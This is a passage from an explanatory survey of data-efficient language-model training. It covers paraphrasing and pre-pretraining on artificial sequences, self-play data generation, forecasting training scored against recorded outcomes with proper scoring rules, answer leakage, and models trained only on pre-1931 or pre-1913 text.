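The choice of model to write the new text also matters, because a commercial chatbot that rewrites a company's manuals may add facts it learned elsewhere. Those facts may be useful, but a model trained on the rewritten text is then learning from more than the manuals. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining avoids this by using a model trained only on the fixed collection. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) used a separate ready-made model to paraphrase its text,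 so its paraphrasing results may partly reflect outside knowledge.

### Practice on artificial sequences

Some researchers have tried pre-pretraining, in which a model learns to predict meaningless artificial sequences before training on ordinary text. One kind of sequence consists of brackets of many types, each of which must eventually close. To predict them, the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open, which may help it later with nested clauses. Another kind comes from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The model has to infer the rule from the grids it has seen. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) also tests music and protein sequences.

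Such practice alone can prepare a model to learn much of a language's structure from its prompt. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens (2026) trained a model with 300 million weights only on sequences from randomly generated artificial processes, then gave it Wikipedia text in six languages. Its predictions started at chance, a loss of 8 bits per byte. After it had read a million bytes with its weights frozen, the loss had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language.

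It is unclear whether such practice is a good use of computing power. Earlier studies reported that pre-pretraining on cellular automata lowered perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, by more than 5%. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% reduction with the original settings. When they changed the range of random values from which the network starts, both models improved, but the one without pre-pretraining improved more, and the difference between them disappeared.

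*Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested pre-pretraining, in which a model trains on artificial sequences before ordinary text. With the same total computing power, pre-pretraining never beat training on ordinary text alone, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. With extra computing power, it helped when there were 50 million or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but not when there were 1 billion. One reason may be that the models lost their skill with the artificial sequences once they moved on to language. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training prevented this loss but did not significantly improve the models' language. The gain from pre-pretraining also varied between languages, between ways of splitting text into tokens, and sometimes between repeated runs of the same experiment.

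The benefit still appears at 50 million to 100 million tokens, which is within the range of language a person encounters. Practice with structure may therefore matter more for a learner with as little text as a child gets than for one with trillions of tokens.

Researchers at Tel Aviv University and Stanford went further by having one model generate training data for another. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), both models, a generator and a learner, start from random weights. The generator writes short programs in a very simple language that can in principle express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the learner trains to predict their output one byte at a time.

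It is hard to decide which programs make good exercises. The researchers settled on a reward for the generator that compares the direction in which an exercise would push the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have been moving over the second half of training so far. An exercise the learner has mastered barely pushes the weights, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so the reward is high only for exercises that continue what the learner has recently managed to learn. The researchers had first considered rewarding the generator when the learner found a sequence hard to predict, but random bytes are as hard to predict as any sequence can be and contain nothing to learn.

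The generator soon produced well-known mathematical patterns, including a Fibonacci sequence by round 512. Random sampling of programs would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce that sequence. The learner got better at predicting real text, images, speech, music and DNA, although it had trained on none of them, and its loss fell in a regular way as computing power increased. However, the researchers used real text and DNA to choose the training settings, so the experiment relied partly on real data. A simpler method that trained on artificial grammars did better on text and code.

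Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by splitting the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

Here D_c is the amount of information the model has about the particular world that produced the data, such as names, dates and the spelling of words. D_u is how much it has learned of the structure common to many kinds of data, such as copying, counting and nesting. Self-play can keep increasing D_u as long as more computing power is available, but it leaves D_c at zero. When the university announced the work in November 2026, the Tel Aviv researchers also said that the method cannot teach a model facts about the real world, according to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data*.

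It may still help a model to learn those facts faster. Science X's *AI learns to predict the world without ever seeing it* reports that models learned faster from real data after self-play. However, those models had fewer than 25 million weights, and Stern and colleagues got their discouraging results with models up to 35 times that size. They did not test self-play, which could remain more useful in larger models than fixed artificial sequences because it adapts its exercises to the learner.

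### Reasoning before predicting

In ordinary pretraining, a model uses the same amount of computation on every token, whether it is the second half of a common phrase or the answer to a long calculation. In reinforcement pre-training, the model writes out some reasoning before it predicts what comes next in an ordinary text. The training program checks the prediction against the text and makes reasoning that led to a correct prediction more likely.

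Much writing leaves out the thinking behind it. A mathematics textbook, for example, may skip two steps between one line and the next. A model that works out those steps gets practice in algebra, and it can check its result against the next line. It can check a forecast the same way if a record shows what happened. In related methods, a model writes down the reasoning that probably lay behind a passage, then trains on both. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that this extracts more from the original text and may also teach reusable patterns of reasoning.

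The program that checks the prediction will reward a model for the right word even if it got there by bad reasoning. Many words are also matters of style or chance, which reasoning can't predict. Reasoning helps most where the earlier text determines what follows, as in mathematics and code, and least where the next sentence reports something new, such as a measurement. It also takes a lot of computation, because the model may write hundreds of tokens to predict one.

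### Whether the gains would hold for frontier models

All of these experiments were small by current standards. Kim and colleagues pretrained on at most 1.6 billion tokens, about one ten-thousandth of what Trinity Large trained on. They found similar multipliers at each of four dataset sizes, the smallest being 200 million tokens, and their fitted curves predict that the gain will persist with more data.

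Qin and colleagues are less optimistic. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, and added repeated or paraphrased text. Their scaling law treats D fresh tokens and D′ extra ones as equivalent to D + η × D′ fresh tokens, where η is the value of an extra token. As D′ grows, η falls so quickly that the extra tokens are never worth more than R × D fresh ones. The limit R depends on the model's size and the number of fresh tokens per weight.

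The constants fitted by Qin and colleagues imply that at 20 fresh tokens per weight, unlimited repetition could make the text worth about 5 times as much to a model with 600 million weights, about 2.5 times as much at 7 billion weights, and 1.5 times at 100 billion. Paraphrasing works better than repetition for very small models but becomes nearly useless at 7 billion weights. The figures for 7 billion and 100 billion are extrapolations well beyond the models they trained, and don't cover ensembles or distillation. Developers of large models evidently still find some rewriting worthwhile, as Arcee did for Trinity Large.

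Qin and colleagues found that repeated text becomes less valuable as the number of training tokens per weight rises, but Chai and Xiong found that it becomes more valuable. They also found that model size makes little difference once that ratio is fixed. They attribute the disagreement to Qin and colleagues' use of a fitted formula to infer the value of repetition. They argue that small errors in the formula can have large effects, and that it cannot represent runs in which repetition made the model worse. Chai and Xiong compared each run directly with measured results for fresh text, which is more convincing, but their largest model in this comparison had only 361 million weights. It is still unclear how much repetition would help a frontier model.

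In a more practical setting, Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta had already pretrained, and trained it further on mathematical text. Averaged together, eight copies that each trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a single model that trained on 73 billion. Part of this advantage came from better training settings, which would probably have helped the single model too. Still, the result suggests that these methods are most useful for specialised subjects in which good text is scarce.

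Loss is also an imperfect measure of what a model has learned. Qin and colleagues found that loss predicted performance on standard tests well, whether a model had trained on fresh, repeated or paraphrased text. But because every token counts equally toward the loss, a model can lower it considerably without learning a given rare fact.

Even if the best multiplier held at every scale, most of the gap between models and people would remain. With a multiplier of 12.9, Trinity Large would need 1.3 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. That is about 6,600 times as much text as Patel allows a person, down from 85,000 times. Closing the whole gap would take more than 16 halvings, and this multiplier provides fewer than four. Developers also can't multiply it by the roughly sevenfold reduction in text that the Chinchilla formula predicts for an infinitely large model. The two reductions overlap,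 because q0 already uses a model far too large for its text.

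## Using recorded outcomes to score predictions

News archives record how thousands of elections, court cases and takeover bids ended, but ordinary pretraining gives no special weight to the few tokens that report these outcomes. Another kind of training has the model forecast a past event from what people knew at the time, and scores only how well the forecast matches the outcome. Because the outcome is already in the archive, the forecast can be scored immediately.

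### Turning a past event into practice

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model this way on forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a past date and set aside every news article published after it.
2. Have a language model write a yes-or-no question from the earlier articles, about something that should happen or fail to happen within days or weeks.
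3. Give the question and the earlier articles to the model in training, which writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability.
4. Have a separate model, which can read later articles but not the forecast, look up what happened. Discard the question if the answer is unclear.
5. Score the probability against the outcome.
6. Adjust the weights so that reasoning that led to better scores becomes more likely.

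The researchers prepared all 5,120 training questions and their answers before training began. A person answering the same questions as they arose would have had to wait the whole seven months to learn all the results.

In some later projects, the model also does its own research. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), it can search the web up to three times per question, open pages and fetch financial data, with filters meant to block anything from after the question's date. In *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model searches a frozen collection of news and forecasts the same event as of several earlier dates, nearly four on average. A single outcome can then score both an early forecast based on little evidence and a later one based on more.

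### Why an honest probability scores best

A forecast of 60% isn't wrong just because the event fails to happen, so the score has to reward good probabilities over many questions. The most common one is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.6, so that 60% of such events happen. A forecaster who reports p will score, on average,

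0.6 × (1 − p)² + 0.4 × p² = (p − 0.6)² + 0.24

The 0.24 comes from chance, and the forecaster can't remove it by changing p. The other term is zero only when p is 0.6. Reporting 0.5 or 0.7 gives an average of 0.25, reporting 0.9 gives 0.33, and reporting 1 gives 0.40. A score is called a proper scoring rule if, as here, the forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability the evidence supports.

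Simpler scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the average penalty would be 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the model would learn to claim certainty. Rewarding only correct answers also fails. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, and the model's stated probabilities became so unreliable that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero.

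Turtel and colleagues used another proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.001 loses 6.9 points if the event happens, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. This may be why the forecasting company Mantic found training steadier with the Brier score, as it reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

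Developers can turn the Brier score into a reward by subtracting it from 1. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. The table shows how four attempts at one question differ from their average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average, if 60% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.255 | +0.245 | −0.055 |
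| 0.5 | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.025 |
| 0.6 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +0.035 |
| 0.8 | +0.195 | −0.305 | −0.005 |

On any single question, a worse forecast than 0.6 gets the best score. If the event happens, training most strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to 0.8, and if it doesn't, the reasoning that led to 0.3. The forecast of 0.6 scores best only over many questions, which is why this kind of training is noisy.

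The standard version of the algorithm, group relative policy optimization, also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye and colleagues proved that this can make a proper scoring rule improper. In the example, the rewards are less spread out if the event happens (0.165) than if it doesn't (0.201), so dividing by the spread gives the first case too much influence. If those four forecasts were typical of the model, training would push it towards about 0.65 instead of 0.6. In their experiments, dividing made the forecasts too extreme, although the model's favoured outcome was right about as often as before. Turtel and colleagues, Mantic, and Chandak and colleagues all leave out the division.

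### What the training achieved

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an openly available model with 32 billion weights, and tested it on 293 questions people had written for the forecasting website Metaculus. Its Brier score improved by 27%, from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many weights scored 0.211. The trained model was also better calibrated. The average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened fell from 22 percentage points to 10.

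The starting score of 0.247 was barely better than answering 50% every time, so the model had a lot of room to improve. The outcomes contain very little information. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so 5,120 of them carry no more information than about 1,300 tokens of ordinary text, at the 4 bits per token that Knoche assumes. The training therefore probably taught the model few new facts about the world, but helped it make better use of what it already knew and read.

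An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet money on questions like these. The model's score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. These numbers are higher because many of the questions had more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them.

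To find out what had improved, the researchers saved the articles the model retrieved before and after training, and had both versions forecast from each set. Given the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. Using the articles it had retrieved itself improved its score by only about another 0.014. Even with no articles, it scored 0.035 better than the untrained version. So most of the gain came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities, and part of that came from more sensible default guesses.

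Evidence still matters during training. Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 questions and measured it on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. With research notes and special forecasting tools, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above that of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the notes and tools, it started lower and gained only 3 points.

Chandak and colleagues used far more questions. They had language models turn 248,321 news articles into 52,183 questions with short answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. A model that reasons badly will seldom guess the right name, though it would get a yes-or-no question right about half the time. But the Brier score gives little reward for a correct answer offered with low confidence, so a model trained on that score alone answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. An extra reward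 for correct answers cut this to 4%. The resulting model, with 8 billion weights, had a better Brier score than one with 120 billion. In tests with a similar model, the gains kept growing as the researchers added questions.

Afifi and colleagues trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 new ones. It practically tied with Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, at about 5% of the cost, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 (lower is better). But both models did slightly worse than they would have by always answering 50%. The questions were hard, since the researchers had excluded any whose market prices implied a nearly certain outcome. Still, the market's own prices, which the models could not see, scored 0.189.

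### Waiting for the answers instead

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to forecast events that had not happened yet. Every evening, each model researched 500 questions due to resolve the next day. The following evening, the system looked up the answers and used them to adjust the models' weights. After eight days, all three models forecast better.

The researchers discarded about 36% of the questions because their answers were not available on schedule. At that rate, eight days would produce about 2,600 scored questions, all of them about the very near future. A question that takes a year to resolve would delay this kind of training by a year. But the answers to live questions can't leak, because nobody knows them yet.

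People could also practise on the past. One proposal is for schools to teach history by having students study patterns in well-known events, then forecast the outcomes of obscure ones they had never read about. Teachers would mark the forecasts against what happened. Critics object that the background material would come from historians who knew the outcome and chose details to fit it, and that teachers could pick examples to suit their politics. This practice would also be slow. At ten minutes a question and an hour a day, a student would need more than two years to answer 5,120 questions.

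### How AI compares with expert forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with them on a test called ForecastBench. In the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress, and the institute expected AI to catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, earlier than expected, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

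The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with predictions from AI systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving systems with a fixed set of human predictions. The institute concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human predictions in the autumn.

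Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that forecasters receive the market price with these questions. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, none had beaten that price after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their parity on these questions may therefore partly mean that both stayed close to the market price.

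In September 2026, AI systems also won a forecasting contest against people, taking first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered events no more than four months ahead. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still clearly ahead of the bots as recently as the second quarter of 2025.

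These successes don't show how well training on past outcomes works, because many of the leading systems rely mainly on ready-made language models and good research software. Mantic beat most professional forecasters in a 2025 tournament without this training. Speed is a large part of these systems' advantage. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour.

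Developers also use recorded outcomes to test changes to a system. They run it on past questions, change its instructions or its data, and run it again on the same questions to see whether the forecasts improve. A human forecaster can't do this, because people can't choose to forget the answers.

### When the answer leaks

A language model pretrained on text about an event may recall the outcome instead of predicting it, and it can't forget the outcome on request. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that questions about such events are useless for training as well as for testing, because a model that remembers the answer earns the full reward without searching or reasoning.

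Researchers therefore try to use only events from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. This rules out most of the centuries of outcomes recorded in newspapers. Turtel, Chandak, Ye, Mantic and their colleagues each used outcomes from a period of less than a year and a half, so the method has saved only months of waiting so far. Each new model also has a later cutoff, so some questions that worked for earlier models can't be used with it.

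A model's training cutoff may be uncertain. Qwen3's developer has not published one, and the models give inconsistent dates when prompted. Chandak and colleagues trained them on events up to April 2025, when the models were released, so their original training data may have covered some of the earlier events.

Telling the model to ignore everything it knows about events after a certain date is only a partial remedy. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested this with facts that the models demonstrably knew. With a basic instruction, GPT-4o answered as if it didn't know the later facts in 65% of cases when those facts were the answer, and in 51% when they only affected the answer causally. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the second figure to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up more of what it was supposed to ignore. The best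 prompts had the model first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates, which raised the two figures to 74% and 66%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites another study, by Li and colleagues, which also found that telling a model to forget is a poor substitute for real ignorance.

Failures this frequent would ruin the training, because the attempts that used forbidden knowledge would usually score best and the training would reinforce them. Lee and colleagues suggest using events that models remember poorly, or mixing in invented events with different outcomes. A more thorough solution is to train a model only on old texts.

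Search results can leak answers too, even when the search engine restricts them by date. Websites update articles without changing the date, and a search engine may rank a page highly because of something that happened later. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites instead of live search, and left out everything from the month before each question resolved. Afifi and colleagues searched the live web but blocked prediction-market sites, removed results dated after the cutoff, and had another language model check each remaining page for clues.

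Strict filters also remove legitimate evidence. In one published example from Afifi and colleagues, a model had to predict, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June. The filters rejected two pages the model tried to open, and the newest source it cites is from August 2024. In its notes, the model treated the 2024 election campaign as ongoing. It gave a probability of 20% and no meeting took place, so it received an excellent Brier score of 0.04 even though its research was almost two years out of date.

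A question may also contain its own answer. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected from their generated set included the answer in the wording or background text, despite instructions not to include it. Training on the uncorrected questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

### Hindsight and overconfidence

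Besides causing leakage, knowledge of the outcome can distort training by affecting which questions get written. A question written from an article about a minister's resignation exists because the minister resigned, and few newspapers report that a minister is still in office. A model trained on such questions could learn to predict that most events it is asked about will happen. Turtel and colleagues reduce this problem by writing questions only from news published before the outcome. But they discard questions without a clear answer, and it is probably harder to confirm that something did not happen than that it did, so some of the bias may remain.

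Late reporting can also make a "forecast" easy. If a newspaper describes a scientific breakthrough weeks after it happened, earlier articles may already mention it. Prediction markets avoid some of these problems because people write the questions in advance, but the questions cover a narrow range of topics. About a third of the training questions that Afifi and colleagues took from Polymarket were about cryptocurrency and finance.

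Long training on a fixed set of questions can also make a model overconfident. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities across many different events, but each question in the set has only one outcome. When a question is repeated, the model can score better by having memorised the answer. Lee and colleagues warn that this can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and that a model making such forecasts is probably no longer basing them on the evidence.

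The simplest remedy is to stop early. Afifi and colleagues made only one pass through their questions. In Thinking Machines' worked example, *Forecasting with RL*, one pass over 1,024 questions raised the average reward on new questions from 0.800 to 0.826, and a second pass raised it only to 0.829. Another remedy is to combine the outcome with the market's estimate. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier project that accepted a forecast if it matched the market price or was up to 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. But a model that learned only from market prices would have difficulty beating the market.

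### Questions that share a cause

A collection of 10,000 questions may contain much less information than its size suggests. If 100 of the questions ask whether different share prices will rise in the same month, a market crash could decide nearly all of them. A model that did not predict the crash would then get nearly all of them wrong for the same reason.

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. If the average score on independent questions has a variance of σ²/n, then grouping them into sets of m related questions, where any two scores in a set have a correlation of ρ, multiplies that variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The effective sample size is therefore

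n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 10,000 questions in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions is 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 10,000 / 20.8, or about 480. Adding more questions to the same 100 groups would hardly help, since this number could never exceed 500. Adding another 100 groups would double it to about 960. The formula is exact for an average score but only a rough guide to how much a model can learn. In both cases, more varied events help more than extra questions about the same events.

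The 5,232 questions in the Thinking Machines example come from 869 events. A football match between Paris Saint-Germain and Real Madrid, for instance, produces three questions, one for each team winning and one for a draw. The example keeps all questions about an event together, in either the training set or the test set, so that a model can't learn from one question that Paris won and use this to answer the other two. Ye and colleagues treat each event as a single unit when they calculate their margins of error.

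These precautions can't remove causes that affect a whole period. For example, Lee and colleagues say that a model trained on economic forecasts during a boom might do badly in a recession. The usable questions all come from the short time since the model's cutoff, which may not include a recession.

### Whether the skill transfers

Some of what a model learns carries over to other kinds of questions. Han and colleagues trained their models only on yes-or-no questions, but the models also improved on a test that included multiple-choice questions and numerical forecasts. Chandak and colleagues found that their model became better calibrated on general-knowledge and science questions, which don't involve predicting the future. The model seems to have learned something general about when its answers are likely to be wrong.

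But the transfer is incomplete. Training only on questions with short written answers did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so Chandak and colleagues had to include both kinds. Their model's forecasts became more consistent with most, but not all, of the rules of probability the team tested. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, one measure of inconsistency between the probabilities of an event and its opposite rose by 46%.

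Decision-makers often need conditional forecasts, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement. Causal questions are even harder, because a bad economy may both cause a government to lose an election and continue afterwards, whoever wins. Historical records show only one version of events, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

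Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI then solved one. Some experts regard the repeated misses as one large correlated error, since different AI abilities tend to improve together. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies works badly in this field. If they are right, training on more questions from other fields might not correct the error.

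Long-term forecasts are the least tested. Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolved within weeks, and Afifi and colleagues used questions that resolved within 90 days. Skill at these forecasts may not carry over to 20-year forecasts, which depend more on slow changes in technology or population than on this month's news. Researchers could test 20-year forecasts without waiting, but only with a capable model that knew nothing about the past 20 years.

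## Predicting scientific results from earlier literature

Scientific papers record outcomes too. If a model could predict the results of experiments from earlier papers, laboratories could skip some experiments, or at least run the most promising ones first. Researchers have tested such predictions on individual studies and are starting to test them on whole discoveries, such as the theory of relativity.

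### Single studies

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Xiaoliang Luo, Bradley Love and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test called BrainBench. The team wrote a second version of abstracts from recent neuroscience papers, changing each result to a different but plausible one. For example, one version might report that a drug improved memory, and the other that it made memory worse. The researchers calculated a model's loss on both versions and counted the one with the lower loss as its prediction. On average, the models picked the real result 81% of the time and 171 human experts did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much worse when they were given only the passage that differed between the versions, so they were also using what the abstract said about the study's background and methods.

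*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could forecast the results of 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In such an experiment, different groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 answer as various kinds of people would, and used the difference between the simulated groups' answers as the forecast. Across 476 effects, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results, at least as high as that of human forecasters. For unpublished studies, which the model could not have read, the correlation was 0.90. Correlation ignores scale, so forecasts that were all twice the real effects would still have a correlation of 1. Survey experiments also suit a language model unusually well, because both the treatment and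 the response are text.

Results in machine learning are harder to predict. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models and human experts which of two research ideas had done better on standard tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. On pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time and human experts 48.9%, which is no better than chance. The system was right on 77% of all 1,585 test pairs, but got 63.6% on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than chance even with the same search tool. So general knowledge of the literature wasn't enough, and the model needed training on recorded outcomes.

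Results in the natural sciences are less encouraging. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models correctly predicted 14–26% of experimental outcomes, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20% regardless of their confidence.

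This greatly affects how many experiments a forecast could save. If a laboratory skipped the ten experiments whose results seemed most predictable and relied on forecasts instead, it would end up with about two false beliefs if the forecasts were 80% accurate, and about eight if they were 20% accurate. Using forecasts to decide which experiment to run first is safer, because the experiment still corrects a bad forecast. A developer with two ideas and money to test one would benefit from Wen and colleagues' system, even though it is only 77% accurate.

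High scores on published studies can also mislead, because journals prefer positive results. Suppose 90 of 100 published trials of a type of treatment succeeded, while another 100 trials failed and were never published. A model that always predicts success would score 90% on the published trials but only 45% on all 200, and the score on all 200 is the one a laboratory needs when deciding what to run next.

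Some results are also easy to guess. If most studies in a field confirm what their introductions lead readers to expect, a model can do well by reading the introduction. Comparing models with human experts helps account for this, because experts can guess the obvious results too. Results may also leak into a model's training data, since a paper may circulate as a preprint or conference talk long before its journal publication date.

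### Models trained only on old texts

A major discovery often changes the question researchers are asking, whereas a single study usually addresses an existing one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed a general version, in which an AI system gets the knowledge that preceded a breakthrough and has to reproduce the breakthrough. In a later version of the proposal, a committee picks a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. Experts act as the system's research assistants and supply the result of any experiment it asks for that was possible at the time, carrying out the experiment themselves if necessary. That would make the test partly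 interactive, whereas Hassabis's question is only about existing records.

Modern models are trained on many accounts of relativity and can't reliably ignore them on request, so developers have to train new models from scratch on old text. The largest with a detailed public description is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion weights, and its training text stops at 1900, before either of Einstein's theories of relativity. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens.

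Luo and colleagues tested all three models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
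| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Tests like this are somewhat unfair to models trained on old text because the wording is modern. Luo and colleagues took questions from another test, about how everyday situations continue, and rewrote them in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM score close to chance on the harder school science questions, so we shouldn't expect them to find a new theory of gravity.

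Talkie has shown a little ability to go beyond its training data. Levine and colleagues gave it a few example programs in Python, a programming language that appeared some 60 years after its cutoff, and let it make 100 attempts at each new problem. It solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, the example encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That took some grasp of how to undo an operation, but it is far easier than discovering relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest the helicopter, the photocopier and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as further discoveries to test.

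They planned to follow talkie in the summer of 2026 with a model comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In September, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. They used it to study how talking to a model from 1930 changes people's view of the past, not to look for discoveries. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) extends the approach to classical Chinese.

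### Keeping later knowledge out

An old library book may contain a modern introduction, a catalogue stamp or the wrong date. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to recognise phrases from after 1930 and remove the documents containing them, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and list the laws he signed, and the current one has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern systems that turn page images into text can make the problem worse because they sometimes insert modern facts.

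Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and built the list of tokens only from old text. They were also concerned about the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Part of this training for Talkie used conversations with Claude and Claude's ratings of Talkie's answers. For TypewriterLM, every answer in the training examples had to come from a text written before 1913 and use only words from that text and a few common words such as "the".

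To look for leaks, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured each model's loss on descriptions of them. The loss rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards for the historical models, but stayed fairly flat for a modern model. They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events and give the year. The chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and the better-informed chat version of TypewriterLM showed some knowledge of 0.6%.

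More may have leaked than these low figures suggest, because both models also fail to recall most events from before their cutoffs. The same version of TypewriterLM gave a correct year and explanation for only 6.2% of those events, and talkie for 34.5%. A larger model trained on the same text might remember the leaks much better.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the library had dated by their first issue. This kind of error could invalidate an Einstein test. *Annalen der Physik*, the German journal that published Einstein's main papers on both theories of relativity, began in 1799, so a collection that dated its volumes the same way could put those papers in the training data labeled more than a century too early.

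### What a 1911 test could show

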